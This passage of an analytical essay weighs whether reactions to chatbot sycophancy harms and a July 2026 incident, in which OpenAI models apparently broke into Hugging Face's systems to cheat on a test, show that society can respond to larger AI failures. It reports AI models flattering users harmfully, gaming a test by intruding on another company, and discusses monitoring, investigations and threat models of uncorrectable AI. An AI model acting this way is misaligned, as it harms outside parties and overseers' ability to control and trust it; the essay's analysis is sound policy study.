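Congress has moved more slowly. Senators introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in 2022, and it cleared a committee that year, but it had not become law by the summer of 2026. The chatbot bills had also cleared committees within about a year, so their early progress doesn't show whether they will do any better.

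A law passed quickly can also fail in court. Axios notes that many state laws on children's online safety have lost First Amendment challenges. Disclosure rules and crisis protocols may be fairly easy to defend, but a ban on flattery restricts what a chatbot can write, so companies have a stronger argument against it. The ruling in *Garcia* left open whether a chatbot's words are protected speech.

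### What the laws leave alone

These laws give adults little beyond disclosure and crisis referrals, although most of the alleged victims in the November 2025 lawsuits were adults. Under Adam's Law, a company can avoid checking ages by giving all its users most of the children's protections, including the rule on flattery. But few companies are likely to choose this, because they would also have to limit adults to two hours a day unless they knew those users weren't children.

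State laws also leave training mostly unregulated. They cover what a chatbot writes and what a company discloses, but let companies choose which reward signals to use. This is often sensible, because legislators can't predict which training method will work best, and a company that has to reduce flattery may need to change its training anyway. However, the laws only pressure companies to do this for conversations with children.

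Officials knew they could ask for more. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general sent 13 AI companies a list of 16 safeguards, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces. They asked companies to train the people who rate chatbot replies to deal with sycophancy, test models for it before release, recall products if they could not control it, and separate safety decisions from revenue decisions. These requests covered users of all ages and addressed the causes of OpenAI's April 2025 failure. California adopted versions of some of the safeguards, such as pre-release assessments and independent audits, but only to protect children.

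The duty to assess risks before release is the most important change in any of these laws because it applies to models that have not yet harmed anyone. A state could later extend this duty to other dangers. For now, the assessment covers harm to children from using companion chatbots, so it would not have to cover whether the underlying model could break into computer systems or deceive its developers. California handles those risks under a separate 2025 law on frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, and a Senate draft of September 2026 would also treat them separately.

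## What the response suggests about larger AI failures

Most chatbot laws leave the dangers of advanced AI to other legislation, so they are only indirect evidence of how people would respond to a larger failure. How useful that evidence is depends on how much such a failure would have in common with chatbot harms. An intrusion by OpenAI's models in July 2026 is a useful second case because it was much closer to what AI safety researchers had worried about.

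### Chatbot harms on the eight criteria

Advocates of a halt to AI development drew up eight conditions for an effective warning. The table shows how well the chatbot cases of 2024 to 2026 meet each one.

| Criterion | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Pass | The harms have already happened. |
| Timely | Pass | Companies could still withdraw or retrain the models, as OpenAI did in April 2025. |
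| Visceral | Pass | Parents testified about their children's deaths, and anyone could read what the chatbots had written. |
| Sudden | Fail | The cases emerged one at a time over two years, often months after the harm. |
| Unexpected | Uncertain | Few people had predicted that flattery would do serious damage, but many already expected technology companies to harm children. |
| Attribution | Pass | Most news articles presented the chatbot's behaviour as the main cause, although scientists have not settled how much harm chatbots do. |
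| Backlash | Uncertain | Many people blamed particular companies, but ChatGPT's weekly users still doubled to a billion. |
| Response availability | Uncertain | Campaigners could adapt child-safety rules, but nobody had an equally practical proposal about developers' weak control of their models. |

The advocates think a warning must meet all eight criteria, so the chatbot harms fall well short. Their view correctly predicts the effect on AI development in general, since no government restrained it in response to these harms. But about a dozen states passed chatbot laws, so a harm doesn't have to be sudden to produce a narrow law. Lawyers and campaigners partly made up for the lack of a single shocking event, because each lawsuit or hearing gave reporters something to cover on a particular day.

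The best predictor of what legislators did was which responses were already available to them. They restricted children's use of chatbots, which they knew how to do from regulating social media, and mostly left training methods alone.

### Why this response was relatively easy

The best-known victims were children, and few politicians want to defend a vote against protecting teenagers. Adults are a rough comparison. They used the same products and made similar allegations, but most of the new laws do little for them. If a larger failure mainly harmed adults or businesses, legislators might again do less.

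Families could also show what had happened. A chatbot's message to a suicidal teenager can disturb people who have no technical training. If an AI system does something dangerous on a developer's computers, the developer holds the records, and specialists may need weeks to interpret them.

Experience with social media gave lawyers a legal theory to argue and legislators provisions to copy. An AI system that exceeds its instructions has no precedent that close, although computer-crime and product liability law cover parts of the problem.

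The remedies were easy to implement. OpenAI launched parental controls 34 days after the Raine lawsuit, and researchers later removed most of GPT-6 Astra's flattery with a paragraph of instructions. Companies still left a lot of everyday flattery in place, probably because users like it. If companies won't fully adopt an easy remedy, it is even harder to expect them to adopt a difficult one.

Finally, nobody had to slow AI development. A company could add age checks and still release its next model on schedule. Slower development would cost companies revenue and might make a country lose its lead. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump opposes a slowdown because China could gain an advantage.

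The chatbot cases were easier to respond to in most ways, but a larger failure might be easier in others. It could be sudden, hurt thousands of people at once and leave no doubt that AI was responsible. Governments also have emergency powers for national security threats that they would not use over a sycophantic chatbot.

### The Hugging Face intrusion and who called it a warning

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing some of its models when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to try to cheat on the test. Hugging Face described the attack as "different from anything we had handled before" (Cameron, 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*).

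This case lacked most of the features that made the chatbot harms easy to act on. No child was involved, OpenAI held most of the records, and a serious remedy would slow the company's research. But the intrusion was sudden, OpenAI admitted responsibility, and the victim, Hugging Face, was a technology company able to detect and publicise an attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, before OpenAI knew its own models were behind it.

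In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) reports that many people called the intrusion a "warning shot". The immediate damage was limited, but similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, called it "an important wake-up call". An unnamed OpenAI employee told Booth that the intrusion felt like "a big warning shot" to outsiders, but that related incidents had been happening inside the company for some time and staff always tried to patch them.

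The employee's account fits Gwern's prediction that developers will treat early failures as bugs. It also fits a more hopeful view that people overlook small incidents but react to a large enough one.

A month later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also called the intrusion a "warning shot" for the company and for the world. Having said this publicly, OpenAI will find it harder to dismiss the next such incident as a curiosity.

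The security researcher Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's first statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second", as quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. His suspicion is understandable, because announcing that a model is dangerously capable also advertises its capability. But a desire for publicity can't easily explain why OpenAI then delayed its own research. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained instead that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the intrusion implied.

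### What OpenAI committed itself to

OpenAI disclosed its part on July 21, two days after a security alert led it to investigate. In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) promised tighter controls on its research systems, even if they slowed research somewhat. AI executives soon demanded more detail, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided reporters' questions because the investigation was ongoing.

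In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. The extra monitoring may prove more expensive than the pause in the long run. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and estimates that it takes about 20% as much computing power as running the models it covers. When the system raises its most serious alert, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

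Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that the investigation's computing cost was between $4 million and $15 million. The delay to OpenAI's largest planned training run probably mattered much more to the company than that cost.

OpenAI also promised to train models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from other AI agents that have no authority to give them. These changes affect the models' general behaviour and could prevent failures quite different from the intrusion.

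Some of OpenAI's mistakes were familiar, however. An internal team had noticed part of the behaviour in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was. OpenAI later estimated that its monitoring software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but the software was not running on these tests.

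Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o despite some employees' doubts. Supporters of iterative deployment would expect a company to handle its next unwanted behaviour better. OpenAI had learned to test for flattery, but employees who noticed something strange apparently still had no reliable way to make the company act on it. OpenAI has now promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a training run.

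### The outside investigation

OpenAI invited the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine how its models had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's report. By contrast, three months after the GPT-4o failure, no independent group had verified OpenAI's fixes.

*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) explains that the investigation was still very limited. Three people had six days to study well over a thousand long transcripts. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, although that model had taken part in the intrusion. OpenAI did not give them access to the unreleased model behind most of the activity, and let them examine only June 26 to July 13, although the activity had started earlier and continued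 afterwards.

OpenAI may have had good reasons for some of these limits, especially given the short time. But a company under investigation should not choose the investigators and the evidence. Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the three, argued that outsiders should not have to depend on companies to volunteer data.

The law did not require OpenAI to disclose the intrusion. Booth explains that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the main state laws on frontier AI, cover only incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, said that the version New York's legislature passed would have required disclosure, but that lobbying by OpenAI and others weakened it. Such a high threshold defeats much of the purpose of a warning system, because the most useful warnings do little harm.

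Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, approves of some measures in OpenAI's plan but objects that the company considers the problem "mostly prosaic". If Mowshowitz is right, OpenAI has improved its security without addressing why its models behave this way. The criticism goes a little too far, since OpenAI also changed how it trains models and later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour. But nobody yet knows whether the new training removes the tendency or only makes it rarer, and Yudkowsky and Soares had raised the same doubt about sycophancy.

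### Public opinion and the call to pace AI

Pollsters found widespread fear of AI that autumn, but they can't tell how much of it came from the intrusion, because Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew enormous attention between the intrusion and the polls. CBS News found in September that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, which fits the intrusion better than it fits chatbots.

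In the AP-NORC poll, far more people wanted the government to prioritize human control of AI than wanted it to prioritize promoting innovation or competing with China. About half considered promoting innovation highly important. Two-thirds disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. The public would therefore probably tolerate some slowing of AI development, although people who want control in principle may object when a rule affects their job or savings.

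On July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted the option to slow down if it became necessary, but as Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, they did not ask anyone to do so yet. Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it as companies. The number of signatories later reached 1,171.

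The letter probably wasn't a response to the intrusion, though the intrusion may have persuaded some people to sign. The letter doesn't mention Hugging Face. It warns that companies may soon automate AI research and lose the ability to understand the results. A week is also a short time to draft such a letter and collect more than a thousand signatures across competing companies, so the organisers had probably started before the intrusion.

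Company leaders then disagreed about what to do. In August, Axios reported that Anthropic saw no need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed its own safeguards. Days later, OpenAI announced that it had paused such work. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause as a possible guide for the future. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without it. Ortutay and Sanders report that by October, leaders of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. After deaths linked to chatbots, companies had apologised and added safeguards, but apparently had not proposed a pause or slowdown.

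### The Senate draft and the bills that followed

Before the intrusion, Congress had instead been moving toward overriding state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan that would have done so for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

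By September 10, senators from both parties were close to introducing a safety bill, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). One idea under discussion was a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block the release of models it judged unsafe (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A company could challenge a block in federal court, and the law would override state AI laws.

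On September 29, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a joint bill before the November election.

Even if the talks had succeeded, the bill might have had little to do with what happened at Hugging Face. Ted Cruz, one of the three senators leading the talks, described their subject as catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. Those risks come mainly from people misusing AI, whereas nobody had told OpenAI's models to attack Hugging Face. The intrusion may have made senators more willing to act but not determined which risks they wanted to address.

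The proposals became stronger after the election. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that had been put forward by December 4. All would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. None of the three would override stronger state laws. One is from Trahan, whose June draft with Obernolte would have overridden them. That draft was a compromise with a Republican, so Trahan's own views may have changed less than this suggests, but the range of acceptable proposals had clearly widened.

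The White House's SI Force also gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. That is quick, but auditors whom the developers hire may face the same limits as METR and Redwood Research did.

### Speed and depth compared

| | Chatbot harms | Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| First correction | OpenAI starts withdrawing the GPT-4o update three days after completing its release | OpenAI starts stopping the tests on the day of the alert |
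| OpenAI's detailed account | One week after the release | Five weeks after disclosure |
| Outside investigation | None within three months | Published after five weeks |
| Main cost to OpenAI | New tests, retraining and age checks | Delays to frontier research and extensive monitoring |
| Later release decisions | GPT-5.1 released despite slightly worse results on some tests | GPT-6.1 Astra shelved |
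| Legislation | First laws aimed at companion chatbots within about a year of the Garcia lawsuit | Bills, but no federal law, after four and a half months |
| Strongest main proposal | Ban companion chatbots for minors | Let the government block any dangerous advanced model |

OpenAI responded more thoroughly to the intrusion and made much larger sacrifices to do so. Part of the reason is that no customer wants a model that attacks other companies without permission, whereas many users wanted GPT-4o back because they liked how it talked to them. OpenAI's own systems were also at risk, so it had a direct interest in preventing a repeat. A developer might respond less vigorously to a danger that threatened only outsiders.

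It is too early to say that legislators have been slower this time. Four and a half months after Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, California's first chatbot law was still a bill, introduced a little over a month earlier. Congress has not passed a chatbot law. But a state legislature that restricts an app for teenagers faces much weaker opposition than Congress would face if it tried to license the most valuable products of the largest technology companies.

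### Whether anyone drew on the chatbot cases

Hardly anyone seems to have used the chatbot cases to argue for action on larger dangers. OpenAI's two main statements of August 2026 don't mention flattery, delusions or suicide, and neither does *Pacing the Frontier*. The clearest exceptions are the suits that eight states filed against OpenAI in October, which combine claims about chatbots and children with claims about agents and cite the intrusion. Public documents can miss private influence, though. An OpenAI employee who remembered April 2025, for example, might have pushed harder for a pause.

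Some politicians worked on both chatbot harms and catastrophic risk. Schiff co-sponsored a bill on children and chatbots in June and proposed licensing advanced models in December. Cruz helped lead another chatbot bill and the Senate talks on catastrophic risk. They and their staff had already met the companies and studied the subject, which may have helped them move quickly.

Child safety and larger AI risks also competed for legislators' time. Stan reports that Cruz cancelled a committee session planned for before the August recess because he wanted to focus on child safety. Concern about children and chatbots may therefore have delayed work on larger risks for at least a few weeks. People who expect small failures to make a stronger response more likely seldom consider that legislators have limited time and can spend it on a popular problem with an easy remedy instead of a harder one.

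### Aviation, Apollo 1 and COVID-19

People have learned a great deal from some disasters and very little from others. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites aviation as a success. American officials investigate every airplane crash thoroughly and understand aircraft so well that fatal accidents occur less than once in 20 million flight hours. NASA similarly identified the probable causes of the Apollo 1 fire and rebuilt the spacecraft to address them.

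Yudkowsky and Soares use COVID-19 as their example of failure. They argue that even a small chance that a laboratory leak caused the pandemic should have been enough to end the most dangerous virus research, yet it continued largely unrestricted. The question of a leak also became a partisan dispute, which may have left governments less able to address the problem than before.

Investigators know more about the causes of AI failures than about the origin of COVID-19, but less than about the causes of plane crashes. OpenAI identified a reward signal that probably contributed to GPT-4o's flattery. It also found that some of its training had reinforced the kind of cheating that led to the intrusion. It could not trace either behaviour to a particular part of the model. METR and Redwood Research also worked within limits that no airline could impose on official crash investigators.

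These precedents also suggest that better diagnosis must be backed by the power to act on it. Aviation regulators can ground an aircraft until its maker corrects the fault. In December 2026, US legislators were still debating whether to give the government comparable power over AI models.

### A worked Bayesian example

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating a probability given new evidence. The numbers below are invented. Suppose a world is responsive if people handle large AI failures well and unresponsive if they don't. Before the chatbot harms occurred, somebody put the chance that our world is responsive at 40%.

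Now suppose that a response like the one to chatbots had a 90% chance in a responsive world. It was relatively easy, so it also had a 70% chance in an unresponsive one. Out of 1,000 imaginary worlds, 400 are responsive and 360 of those respond to chatbot harms. The other 600 are unresponsive, but 420 of them respond too. The chance that a world with such a response is responsive is therefore:

360 ÷ (360 + 420) = 360 ÷ 780 ≈ 46%

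The estimate rises by only six percentage points because this was an easy test. A failure to respond would have changed the estimate much more. That failure would have happened in 40 of the responsive worlds and 180 of the unresponsive ones, so the estimate would have fallen to 40 ÷ 220, or about 18%.

The result depends heavily on the two invented chances:

| Chance of the response in a responsive world | Chance in an unresponsive world | Estimate afterwards, starting from 40% |
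|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 46% |
| 80% | 30% | 64% |
| 90% | 90% | 40% |
| 40% | 60% | 31% |

The last row represents someone who considers how narrow the response was. If a responsive world would probably have done more, that narrowness is evidence that we don't live in one, even though some response was always likely. People can therefore agree on every fact and still change their estimates in opposite directions, because they describe the evidence differently.

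The intrusion adds evidence, but it isn't a fully independent test because it involved the same company and many of the same politicians. If, even allowing for this overlap, the reaction to it was one and a half times as likely in a responsive world, the estimate would rise from 46% to about 56%.

### The best case for a larger update

One argument for raising the estimate much further is that companies and lawmakers in an unresponsive world could easily have ignored the chatbot harms. The deaths were scattered, scientists disagreed about causation, the companies were rich, and hundreds of millions of people liked the product. OpenAI still retrained its models, and about a dozen states still passed laws, including a few whose governors had close ties to the industry or belonged to a party opposed to regulation. On this view, 30% is a more realistic estimate than 70% for the chance of such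 a response in an unresponsive world.

The reaction to the intrusion strengthens this case because the intrusion had no child victims, public transcripts or easy remedy. It did little lasting damage, yet it was major news, a leading developer paused some of its training, and members of Congress proposed licensing advanced AI. Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted that attempts slightly more serious than the early signs of AI systems trying to escape confinement would not be news. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* recalls people arguing, around 2010, that the world would surely take notice if an AI system tried to escape, but they thought the response to those early signs had been "a collective shrug".

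People may also be getting better at responding. OpenAI investigated itself in 2025 and gave outsiders brief access in 2026. Legislators who had written chatbot bills were soon drafting rules for frontier models. If people learn more about AI and the companies that build it from each failure, they should be better prepared to respond to the next one.

### The best case for no update

The opposing argument is that these responses would have happened under almost any circumstances. Politicians protect children from new technology whether or not they can manage a catastrophe, and a company whose models attack its own systems will improve its security whatever it thinks about superintelligence. Neither response required a government to make a serious sacrifice. When senators discussed a law that might have required one, their talks stalled within three weeks, and Trump continued to oppose any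 slowdown.

People might also be unable to correct a larger failure. In both the sycophancy and companion-chatbot cases, they noticed the problem while they could still switch the models off. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI system a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet. The damage could stay small until a system was capable enough to prevent people from correcting it. If so, how well people respond to failures they can correct does not help predict what would happen in the most important case, a failure they can't correct.

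This argument is persuasive for an AI system that could defeat all human opposition, because no later response would help. It is weaker for the many possible failures of intermediate severity, such as an AI attack that disables hospitals for a week. In those cases, it matters a good deal whether developers investigate quickly, give outsiders access and delay a profitable release, and OpenAI did all three to some extent in 2026. The case for a larger update is therefore stronger for companies than for governments, although the evidence comes mostly from one company that had an unusually strong interest in acting.
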